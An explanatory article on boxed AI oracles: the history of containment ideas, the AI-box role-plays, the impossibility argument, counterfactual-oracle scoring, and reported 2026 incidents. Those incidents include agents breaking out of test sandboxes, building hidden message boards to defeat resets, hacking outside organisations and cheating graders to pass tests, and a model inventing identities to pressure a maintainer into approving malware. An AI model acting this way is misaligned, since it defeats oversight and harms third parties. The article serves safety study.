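# Boxed AI oracles and the risk from AI systems outside the box

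## What is a boxed oracle, and why would anyone build one?

A boxed oracle is a powerful AI system that its developers confine so that it can affect the world only through its answers to questions. The idea comes from AI safety research and dates back to at least the early 1990s. Developers would build one to get some of the benefits of a machine much more intelligent than they are, without first having to make sure its goals are good. Someone who wanted a new drug or a mathematical proof would type in a request, read the reply and decide what to do about it.

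An oracle is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. A boxed oracle is also kept behind physical, software and procedural barriers, called the box, that stop it from affecting the world except through approved channels. Developers can box an AI that is not an oracle, such as a program that writes and runs code on a sealed-off computer, and they can run an oracle with hardly any box around it. According to the wiki entry *Oracle*, however, writers often assume that an oracle is boxed, and some treat the study of oracles and boxed oracles as the same subject.

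*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) describes what a serious box might involve: a metal cage that blocks radio signals, no manipulators and few moving parts, a concrete bunker around it all, and explosives that a human gatekeeper could set off. Armstrong prefers crude barriers to clever ones, because an AI without limbs might hack an advanced electronic lock but could not break down a wall. The developers could also restrict information by limiting replies to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or by resetting the system after every run so that it cannot carry a plan from one question to the next.

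### Genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AIs into four "castes", which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* summarizes. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for another. A sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A tool works more like a route planner and does not pursue goals. Genies and sovereigns are both agents, meaning AIs that take actions themselves, such as running code, using websites or spending money.

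Suppose somebody needs a vaccine. An oracle would return a recipe. A genie would run the laboratory, deliver the doses and stop. A sovereign in charge of public health might decide for itself that the world needed the vaccine, make it, and move on to the next disease. A tool would search through candidate molecules and display the best ones, with no plan for what happened next.

These categories overlap. An oracle could be a tool, or it could be a goal-pursuing system that can act only by answering. According to the guide, Bostrom thinks each caste could more or less emulate the others, so they differ in how people try to control them, not in what they can ultimately do. For example, if a person keeps asking an oracle what to do next and carries out every reply without thinking, the person and the oracle together amount to an agent. A short script could take the person's place. Much of an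 oracle's safety therefore depends on someone judging its replies before acting on them.

An oracle is not automatically the safest caste, because one that works exactly as intended will still serve whoever controls it, including someone with terrible plans, whereas a sovereign with good goals could refuse. An oracle's advantage over a genie is clearer. If developers plan to put a genie behind strong physical barriers anyway, they might do better to give it no ability to act in the world and ask it for blueprints instead.

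### Why confine the system at all?

Developers might box an AI system because it could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals they did not intend. Current AI systems are trained until their behaviour scores well, rather than having their goals written in line by line, and more than one goal could produce the same good scores.

Almost any goal is easier for an AI system to reach if it has more computing power, money and information, and if nobody switches it off or retrains it. So a system that plans well will tend to find it useful to gather resources and avoid interference, whatever its ultimate goal, even if it has no malice and no wish for freedom for its own sake. A stock example, which goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, is a program whose only purpose is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and which takes over the Earth's resources to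 build computers for the job. This tendency would be a nuisance in a system less capable than its overseers, but it would matter a great deal in a far more capable one. Intelligence implies the ability to achieve goals, and Armstrong expects a superintelligent system to be much better at achieving its goals than people are at achieving theirs.

In an argument that *Superintelligence 15* reproduces, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, says an oracle doesn't avoid these problems by only answering questions, because answering a hard question is already a search directed at a target. The system has to plan what to find out, distil what it learns and pick one reply from an enormous number of possible replies. People overlook this because telling someone the time does not feel like pursuing a goal.

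The reply shows that an oracle must optimise something internally, but not that it must have goals about the outside world. A chess program, for example, searches very hard for good moves but has no goals about anything outside the game. It is an open question whether a highly capable question-answerer would stay like the chess program, and the box is a precaution in case it would not. An oracle trained to get high marks for its answers could get them by answering well, but also by acquiring more hardware, influencing which questions people ask it, or gaining some hold over whoever does the marking.

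Armstrong argues that confining an AI should be easier than giving it the right goals, because people disagree about which goals are right. Libertarians, communists, nationalists and religious groups would each want to put their own values into an autonomous AI, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He makes the comparison roughly quantitative with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given description. Specifying a safe oracle seems to take far less description than specifying the values of all these groups. On this heuristic, he estimates that safe general AI is "many orders of magnitude" harder to achieve than a safe oracle, though he adds that nobody needs to take the argument too literally.

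That caution is warranted, since a rule that is short in English may take a long program to express. The same paper lists what a rule about staying in the box would have to cover: the system itself, copies of its code, slightly altered copies, other code that behaves the same way, and collections of smaller programs that together do so. The system would also need a notion of time that it could not redefine to suit itself. "Answers accurately" is hard to specify too, because most interesting questions have many true answers. Choosing among them requires some view of what the reader needs to know, so part of the values problem remains.

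Oracles still seem to have a more modest advantage, which is that people can inspect an answer before anyone acts on it. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that humans could solve given enough time and, once the replies are in, exhaustively testing a random sample of them. If a thousand randomly chosen replies all prove correct, the error rate is very probably below about 0.3%, because at any higher rate *p*, the chance of finding no error, (1 − *p*)^1000, would be under 5%. This holds however many questions the oracle has answered. The test protects well against a system that is often wrong, but poorly against one that gives one harmful answer in a million, because a sample of a thousand would miss that answer 99.9% of the time.

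### How the idea developed

The idea of confinement entered computing independently of AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and fears that the program will leak the data to the program's owner. He identified three kinds of channel through which data could leak: storage that an outsider can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels that were not designed to carry information, such as the load the program puts on the machine. Total isolation would prevent leaks, but he judged it quite impractical because even innocuous requests to the operating system can reveal something. He instead proposed that any untrusted program called by a confined program must also be confined, and that the customer must determine what the program puts into the legitimate and covert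 channels, with the operating system enforcing this for the covert ones. Where enforcement would take too many resources, he suggested limiting how much information a covert channel can carry. These rules rested on a basic requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls. Armstrong's resets and his three permitted answers apply much the same thinking to an AI.

Lampson recognised that a program might not perform as advertised, but he set this problem aside, and it is the central one for an oracle. In his problem, the program may send its output to the caller, and nothing sent by that route counts as a leak. He saw no general technical remedy for a program that cheats its customer, short of certifying the program, but took some comfort from the fact that the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence. With an oracle, the harm could come from the reply itself, and the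 caller may be unable to tell that the reply is wrong.

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, discussed confining superhuman machines, mostly to reject the idea. He credited it to the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could hold such machines within rules or physical barriers and then examine and use the results safely. Vinge thought physical confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of their time. Over some years of thinking, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that happened to lead to release. He also objected to building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less able than unrestricted versions,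 and human competition would then favour the more dangerous ones.

In 2002, Yudkowsky shifted attention from the hardware to the people communicating with the AI. He considered a proposal to seal the AI in secure hardware with a single communication channel to the programmers, and argued that the hardware's security hardly matters if the AI can persuade a programmer to open the box. He supported this with role-plays, whose results he described as anecdotal.

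The philosopher David Chalmers argued more generally in 2010 that a box from which nothing escapes would be pointless, because its makers must at least observe what is inside, and observation lets information out. He also noted that information can enter the box, and that a system with access to human texts can model the psychology of its keepers. He thought boxes were close to hopeless for an AI far beyond human ability, but reasonable for the early stages, and almost certainly safer than giving the first such systems bodies in the physical world.

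Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom then examined oracles at length in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They analysed various methods of control and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In a shorter 2013 paper, Armstrong grouped the methods into limits on what the system can do, attempts to shape its motives, and checks that catch misbehaviour early. He expected the largest gains to come from work on motives, because he thought people probably already had a good idea of how to build the barriers.

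### Where today's systems fall

A language model in a plain chat window, with no access to other software, is close to an oracle because it only takes in text and returns text. The same model becomes an agent once its developer lets it run code, browse the web or send messages. Its trained parameters can be identical, because the difference lies in the software around the model. Lampson similarly wrote of ordinary programs that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not an intrinsic property of the program. A developer who has built an oracle has therefore done most of the work of building an agent, and can make the change quickly.

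Even without tools, a commercial chat model is far from a boxed oracle. Very many people read its replies, and some run the code it writes without checking it. Its servers are connected to the internet, and its training data includes an enormous amount of human writing, which is the inflow of information that worried Chalmers. A coding agent in a test environment is boxed but not restricted to answering questions. Neither system matches the sealed machine with a few careful readers that the early literature had in mind, so experience with them bears only partly on the proposal. When a software barrier fails to contain an agent, that is some evidence about boxes, but much weaker evidence about a system that never had the means to act.

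### Whether the box holds, and whether that is enough

Most of this literature is about whether the box holds, that is, whether the AI inside can get past the barriers or the people who read its answers. But suppose the box holds and a careful developer's superhuman oracle has misled nobody, while a rival runs an unboxed system, an AI of comparable ability without such barriers. The box does not protect anyone from the rival's system. The oracle's answers might, for example by helping people repair vulnerable software or design defences against a new disease, but only if people trusted those answers and acted on them in time.

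Whether a secure box is enough to prevent harm is therefore a separate question from whether an AI can get out of it. Computer security, human psychology and the details of training bear on the risk of escape. The risk from AI systems outside the box depends on how strongly developers compete, how quickly abilities spread between them, and whether defence can keep up with attack.

The two aims can also conflict. An oracle that may say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" is easier to contain than one that writes out full designs, but a defender would probably need the full designs. Careful checking makes the answers safer but delays them. *Superintelligence 15* raises a similar worry about human oversight in general: its drawbacks might be small compared with the catastrophe it prevents, yet still too large for closely supervised AIs to compete with autonomous ones. Vinge had recognized the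 competitive side of the problem in 1993. Later work on boxing mostly concentrated on the barriers and the gatekeepers, and the researcher Kaj Sotala has complained that it treats containment as sufficient.

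## Can a box hold an AI that people still talk to?

An oracle's box always has one deliberate opening, to let the answers out. Its barriers must close every other route and limit the harm that the answers can do. Bostrom called such methods capability control, as opposed to shaping the system's goals. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) lists the ones he discussed: restricting what the system can sense and do, making it depend on rewards that humans control, running it on inferior hardware or data, and setting triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous. A developer who wants useful answers would rely mostly on isolation, limits on the system's information, resets between questions, and the people who read the replies.

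### Isolating the machine

An AI that is physically isolated and has no network connection cannot directly copy itself to another server or break into a company's computers. This holds whatever the AI's goals are, even if nobody understands them. But computers that do useful work usually need some connections for software, logs, login checks and control by staff, and a capable system might misuse any of these.

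OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, found in 2026 that such links are hard to secure. It had reduced the connections between the internet and the computers where it trains and tests its strongest models, but had kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. It then had its own AI agents look for ways through. According to Business Standard, the agents found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services that gave them limited internet access.

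An oracle could work with fewer links. OpenAI was running large numbers of agents that write and execute code, whereas a finished oracle needs little more than electricity, cooling and a line that carries text, and a person could even carry the answers out on paper instead. So we can learn little from OpenAI's result about how a sealed machine would fare, though it is good evidence about the machines developers actually use.

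Isolating an oracle does not prevent harm from people using its answers. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an everyday example. Codex is a coding agent that runs commands on a user's own computer within a sandbox, a software barrier that limits which files and networks a program can reach. With the network switched off, Codex cannot upload anything directly, but it could still alter a file that the user's other software later runs outside the sandbox. Any harm would then come from running that file, even though the sandbox worked as designed. An oracle with no access to files presents the same problem when people use a program it wrote or a molecule it designed.

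### Limiting what the system knows

Developers could address Chalmers's worry about what a system can learn about the people who run it by leaving human psychology and information about the laboratory out of the training data. They could also leave out computer security to make it harder for the system to attack its own hardware.

But asking a boxed AI a useful question also gives it information. Someone who wants a program repaired has to show the system the program. Restrictions also make a system less useful. OpenAI lets Codex read most files on a user's machine because ordinary programming tools depend on them, and it accepts that these may include sensitive files.

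A small piece of outside knowledge can greatly change an AI's behaviour. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents had already got the answer they needed by cheating. But some had gone online and read the test's published paper and code, and they concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. The agents kept attacking for days, which did not raise their score because OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. They might have stopped sooner if they had not known about the published grader, but only the network barrier kept that information from them, and it had already failed.

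### Resetting it between questions

A system that is reset after each answer can't plan to win its reader's trust with fifty honest answers and then mislead them with the fifty-first, unless it would arrive at the same plan afresh each time. Resets only work if later runs can't read anything that earlier runs wrote.

OpenAI's agents got around this kind of separation. Most of them were supposed to work alone. On 12 May one left a note in shared storage asking other agents for a missing file, and over the following weeks agents turned the storage into a message board. The notes stayed in storage after each run ended, so new agents could continue where old ones had stopped. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the storage in early July, but by 8 July the agents had made another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning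 and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

An oracle with no storage shared between runs could still leave itself notes in its answers. The notes would reach a later run if staff pasted an old reply into a new question, or if the developer trained the next version on saved conversations. A policy of resetting the oracle therefore has to cover how readers reuse its answers, though it can't control what they remember.

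### The people who read the answers

Human readers can decline to act on an answer, but they can't catch a danger they don't understand, and what they read may change their minds.

Oversight of a box can also fail without an agent persuading anyone, when a warning does not reach the people who could act on it. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Green (2026), a cryptographer, writes more bluntly in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that the team did nothing about what it saw, and that the company acted only when the agents' traffic crashed the service.

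### Could the system talk its way out?

Yudkowsky's role-plays are the best-known evidence on this question. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for the agreed time but may drop out of character. The gatekeeper may also refuse to open the box for any reason or none. The AI player may not offer real money or favours, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly agrees to open the box. Neither player reveals what they said.

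Yudkowsky played the AI in two such games in 2002 and persuaded both gatekeepers to let him out, though they had said beforehand that no AI could talk them into it. He later played three more with thousands of dollars at stake, won the first, lost the next two, and stopped with three wins in five games overall.

Five games are a very small sample, and the players chose to take part. Because the transcripts are secret, nobody else can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a trained gatekeeper or worked only because it was a game. A gatekeeper who gives in during a role-play releases nothing, so much less is at stake than in a real decision. But the AI player was only human, and a real system might be far more persuasive. The games do show that some people who feel sure they would refuse are wrong, but they are not enough to estimate how likely a real gatekeeper would be to yield.

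Better measurements of AI persuasion now exist. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. The AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money, so the advantage extended to people's actions as well as their stated beliefs.

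This is much stronger evidence that AI can outdo skilled humans than the role-plays provide, but it concerns an easier task. A donation is a small, ordinary act, whereas a gatekeeper would know in advance which request to refuse. An oracle might not need to make that request, though, because it could instead nudge a reader towards trusting a design or skipping a test, which is closer to what canvassers do.

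Requiring a few readers to agree before any risky step is also a much better barrier than letting many readers each act alone. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has a 1% chance of being talked into something harmful. With 100 readers, the chance that at least one is persuaded is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If a risky step instead needs the consent of three people, the chance that all three are persuaded is one in a million. That second figure is too optimistic if all three read the same argument, because whatever convinces one may well convince the others.

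METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warned that an AI system used inside a company might gather human supporters through persuasion or coercion. A case from the summer of 2026 partly fit this warning. The AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a simulated computer network. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model's first efforts failed, and it then invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malware. Anthropic said it was very hard to turn the model away from this plan, even after telling it that the developers were real. An oracle has no accounts it could use to pose as several people. But the testers had given Mythos 5 a technical task, and it turned to deceiving a person when its technical attempts failed.

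Some oracle designs try to remove the motive to manipulate rather than rely on readers to resist it.

### Is containment mathematically impossible?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that perfect containment is impossible in principle. They imagine a procedure, Harm(*R*, *D*), that takes any program *R* and any input *D* and always reports correctly, in finite time, whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans. A controller could then allow every harmless run and block every harmful one. They prove that no such procedure can exist.

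The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no general procedure can solve it in every case. Roughly, if one existed, someone could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behavior and then did the opposite.

Now take any program *T* and input *I*, and build a new program called HaltHarm. It runs *T* on *I*, with no contact with the outside world, and if that run ever finishes, it does something that harms humans. Since the isolated run harms nobody, HaltHarm causes harm exactly when *T* stops:

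Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = true if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

Anyone with the Harm procedure could therefore solve the halting problem by applying it to HaltHarm. That is impossible, so the Harm procedure is impossible too. The authors also assume that a superintelligent system could run any program and would take in data as complex as the state of the world. Predicting whether it will do harm would then include solving the general problem, which is impossible.

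The theorem is correct, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no single procedure can be right about every program and input, and leaves open whether people can establish that a particular system is safe in a particular use. For example, a program that prints "yes" and stops is easy to judge. Even for a fixed system that can run any program, the theorem only rules out a method that works for all possible inputs.

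A controller could also block everything it cannot show to be harmless. This would not hurt anyone, but users would lose answers, perhaps nearly all of them. It would also fail the paper's definition of containment, which requires the controller to let harmless runs proceed. Time limits help as well, because running a program for an hour shows whether it stops within that hour, even though nobody can say in general whether a program will ever stop.

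More fundamentally, the proof is about predicting what a program would do, and a box is a way to avoid needing that prediction. The proof itself depends on isolation, because HaltHarm only works as intended if running *T* in isolation is harmless.

The authors anticipate part of this reply. They say engineers can prove that certain restricted programs behave correctly, and do so for uses such as train scheduling, but that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not be restricted in that way. This is a serious practical worry, since nobody can currently prove that a large language model's next answer will be harmless. But it is a claim about difficulty, which the theorem doesn't measure.

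One of the paper's own examples has since shown that people can sometimes settle every case they need, even when the general problem is undecidable. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016, about 40 candidate programs of one small size remained unresolved. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof. Settling that size took people decades, though the programs are vastly simpler than a modern AI system.

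### What happened in 2026

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) warned that testing a human-level AI might itself be unsafe, because some goals would give the AI reasons to tamper with the test, copy itself onto the internet or convince its operators to do dangerous things. Ten years later, the evidence about boxes comes mostly from tests and training runs, and it concerns agents, not oracles. In these cases, either people left the box open by accident or the system got through a barrier that was in place, and the two are easy to confuse.

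In the July attack on Hugging Face, AI models got past the barrier meant to contain them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) states that the test gave the models no direct internet access, but they first got online on 26 May. OpenAI shut them out in early July after an outage, and they were back online by 8 July. From 11 July they ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data, and by 19 July they also had full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the outside victims were Hugging Face and four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

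An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and it found the link to Hugging Face the next day, 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever scores well when a model attempts tasks) on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold.

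The agents were trying to pass the test, which fits the argument that a system can break out without freedom being its goal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. Some agents refused to take part, while others wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but took part anyway.

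OpenAI was also running the agents with reduced safeguards and without the monitors that read models' written reasoning. It later found that adding the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because the company had since studied the incident closely and knew what to look for. The episode is strong evidence that a capable agent can defeat a software box on its own, but weaker evidence that it could defeat one with working monitors.

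On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking exercises. The models had been told to find a piece of secret information on a fictional network, but a configuration failure left real systems within reach. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one incident per 47,000 runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) dates the misconfigured tests back to April, so discovery took up to about three months.

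Meta reported a similar case on 5 August. The testing company Irregular, which had run that exercise, traced it to the same problem that Anthropic had disclosed. Irregular was also running the tests in May during which Google's Gemini hacked three companies. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. These mistakes show that careful organisations build boxes incorrectly, and that one contractor's error can affect several developers at once. They provide little evidence about whether a correctly built box would hold.

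In some tests, the AI was not boxed. OpenAI distinguishes an exercise by Irregular that was online by mistake from tests by the AI Security Institute, which deliberately turned on internet access to imitate a real attacker's conditions. A count of "AI escapes" that included both would be misleading.

OpenAI's September incident falls between the two groups because people had made the configuration error, but an agent found and used it. On 20 September, the agent got limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that monitors flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look at it three minutes later, and the run stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

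Detection time had thus fallen from weeks to minutes, and the human response was now the slowest part. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss the most serious kind of alert within 30 minutes. The company has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This would shorten the last step, but somebody would still have to give the order.

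The known cases are probably an undercount. OpenAI's agents drew attention in July by overloading a service. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi observed that people noticed the escapes in an earlier OpenAI disclosure because the models had mostly left their sandboxes to report finished work, and that an escape for another reason might have gone unseen. Later reviews found more cases. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June, but the public didn't learn of it until 24 September. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

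### Training offline, and why OpenAI wants more than a box

On 23 October OpenAI announced that it would train its most capable ("frontier") models with no internet access. It cited the state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and it intends to keep the rule until it thinks its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* calls this an "offline world". Each task runs in a sandbox with few permissions, inside a virtual machine that separates it from the physical computer, within a cluster that has its own barrier against the internet, so a system that breaks through one layer should meet another.

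This is a return to the crude barriers Armstrong preferred. It removes the risk that someone tries to restrict a connection but configures it badly. It can't rule out unknown weaknesses. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, concludes from what happened in July that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. The company now uses four kinds of protection: training models to behave as intended (alignment), isolating them, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what they do. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI does not yet think alignment alone can be trusted to prevent harm during research, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring.

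Several layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each independently let through one attempt in ten, one attempt in a thousand would pass all three. But a capable system looking for a way out might find a weakness that several layers share. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and a model guarding the box could have the same blind spots as the one inside if both were built the same way. Monitoring may also get harder. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that reading models' written reasoning may work less well as they do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

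These protections take a lot of computing power and engineering time. OpenAI said monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and Brockman said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes this documentation will develop into the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, though it admits that such rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models.

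Anthropic has taken some comparable steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It has also changed its training to make misbehaviour less likely. The Associated Press timeline, which runs to 24 October, lists no commitment to offline training by Anthropic, Google or Meta, but it mainly records incidents and could have omitted such a commitment.

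OpenAI's box is also temporary. Once a model passes a safety review, employees use it outside the isolated environment, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and then relies more on the model's own behaviour. A boxed oracle would stay isolated, but its developer would reach a similar limit on the box's protection earlier, because the oracle's answers leave the box from the first day.

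## Can an oracle be given no reason to manipulate its readers?

However good the box is, people will read what comes out of it. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to reward an oracle so that it gains nothing by misleading its readers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from a simple, deliberately pessimistic model in which the box is perfect and the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent. At least one of the oracle's possible answers would lead its readers to release it, and release would earn it the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward will always give such an answer.

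Nobody knows whether such an answer exists for careful readers. Developers would not need to find out if they had a design that was safe either way. But release is the only bad outcome in the model. Even if the oracle had no motive to escape, people could still do harm by using a bad answer.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Developers could remove the motive to manipulate by settling the oracle's reward and switching it off before anyone sees its answer. The oracle would then gain nothing by persuading its readers. But it would gain nothing by being right either, so it would have no reason to say anything useful.

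Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle avoids this with erasure events. After the oracle answers, a random draw decides whether people will read the answer. Usually they do, but only after the oracle has received a reward of zero and its episode (the period over which it collects reward) has ended. Occasionally the draw produces an erasure event, E, and nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, a machine records it and rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known.

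Let *F* be the quantity people want to know, such as a company's profit next year, and let *o* be the oracle's forecast of it. Let I_E equal 1 if an erasure event happens and 0 if it does not. The reward is

R = I_E · S(*F*, *o*),

where S is a proper scoring rule. This is a rule under which a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the true expected value of *F*. A common example is minus the squared error. If *F* has mean *m* and variance *v*, and the forecast cannot affect either, then, writing 𝔼 for expected value,

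𝔼[−(*F* − *o*)²] = −*v* − (*m* − *o*)².

The oracle can't affect the first term, and the second takes its best value, zero, when *o* = *m*. Many other rules have the same property. For any smooth, strictly convex function *g*, the rule *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*) is proper, because the slope of its expected value is (*m* − *o*)*g*″(*o*), which is positive when *o* is below *m* and negative when *o* is above it.

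Answers that people read always earn zero, so the oracle's expected reward is

P(E) · 𝔼[S(*F*, *o*) | E].

In an erasure event nobody has seen *o*, so *o* cannot influence *F*, and the calculation above applies. The best answer is therefore 𝔼(*F* | E), the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads the forecast. The design is called counterfactual because people usually do read the answer, but it describes a world in which they didn't.

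The oracle now gets no reward for the effect its answer has on readers. Suppose the profit will certainly be 6 if nobody reads the forecast, the chance of erasure is 1%, and a forecast of 50 would persuade readers to open the box. If people read the answer, the oracle gets zero whether it answered 6 or 50. If the answer is erased, 6 scores zero and 50 scores −(50 − 6)², or −1,936. Answering 50 instead of 6 therefore lowers the oracle's expected reward by 19.36.

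The argument requires that the oracle cannot influence the draw. With squared error, an answer scores zero at best, so an oracle that could affect the draw would have an incentive to avoid erasure. Adding a large constant to every squared-error score would give it an incentive to seek erasure instead. The scoring machine must also be secure, because an answer that nobody reads could still attack the program that scores it. The zero that the oracle receives before people read its answer must stay zero, whatever they do afterwards.

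The design also limits which questions developers can ask. A machine must be able to score the answer without human help, so the developers must specify *F* fully in advance and say where the machine will look it up. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if they would run the trial after an erasure. A forecast about 2050 could not be scored until 2050, which is too late for training. People who lose an answer to erasure must do without it, even in an emergency. Asking a second oracle the same question would defeat the purpose, because the first could then be predicting a world in which people have read the second's answer.

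Within these limits the oracle can be informative. One erasure event can cover many questions, with the scores added together, and the answers can be any length. Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask for the most likely value of a variable together with its probability. The oracle names a value *x* and a probability *o*, and the rule scores *o* against whether *x* occurs. If *g* is increasing as well as convex, the best achievable score rises with the probability of the chosen value, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely value and reporting its probability honestly.

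### The company-profit experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies whose investors and customers react to forecasts. If nobody reads the forecast, the companies earn fixed profits of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 25. If people read it, a company that would have earned *b* instead earns 0.7*b* + 0.6*o*, where *o* is the forecast, so a higher forecast produces a higher profit.

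For the company that would earn 6, the counterfactual oracle's best answer is 6. Once people read that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low.

Now suppose the developers score the oracle on answers that people have read. After seeing 7.8 it might forecast 7.8 next time, but then the profit would be 8.88, and a forecast of 8.88 would produce about 9.53. The process settles where forecast and profit agree:

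*o* = 4.2 + 0.6*o*, so *o* = 10.5.

This forecast is perfectly accurate, and it also raised the company's profit by 75%. Higher profit is harmless, but a self-fulfilling forecast of bankruptcy would have scored just as well. An oracle scored on what happens after people read its answers gets credit for outcomes it helped to cause.

In the experiment, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units learned only from erased answers. Its squared error fell to zero on those answers but not on the ones people read, as expected from the design. Once the network has learned the unread profits exactly, each company whose forecast is read earns 1.3 times that forecast. The read forecasts are therefore too low by between 0 and 7.5, and their squared error averages about 19 across the 26 companies.

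The result confirms that a network trained this way can learn the unread values and ignore the effect of publication. It is weak evidence about manipulation, because the network received only a company's identity and returned a number, so it had no model of its readers and no way to learn one. A better test would use a capable language model that could predict how readers react, and check whether it still answered 6.

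### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An investor who reads a forecast of 6 and then sees a profit of 7.8 might reasonably complain. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, raises this as a general objection to counterfactual answers. People who ask a question expect to read the reply, so the assumption that nobody will read it is false. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes what would have happened had nobody read it, rather than what will happen.

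How much this matters depends on why the reader asked. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many people will catch a disease next month. The oracle predicts 10,000, the public takes precautions, and only 4,000 fall ill. The forecast was far too high, but it gave the ministry the warning it needed. The investor, however, wants to know what the company will actually earn, and could correct the counterfactual answer only by knowing how the market responds to forecasts.

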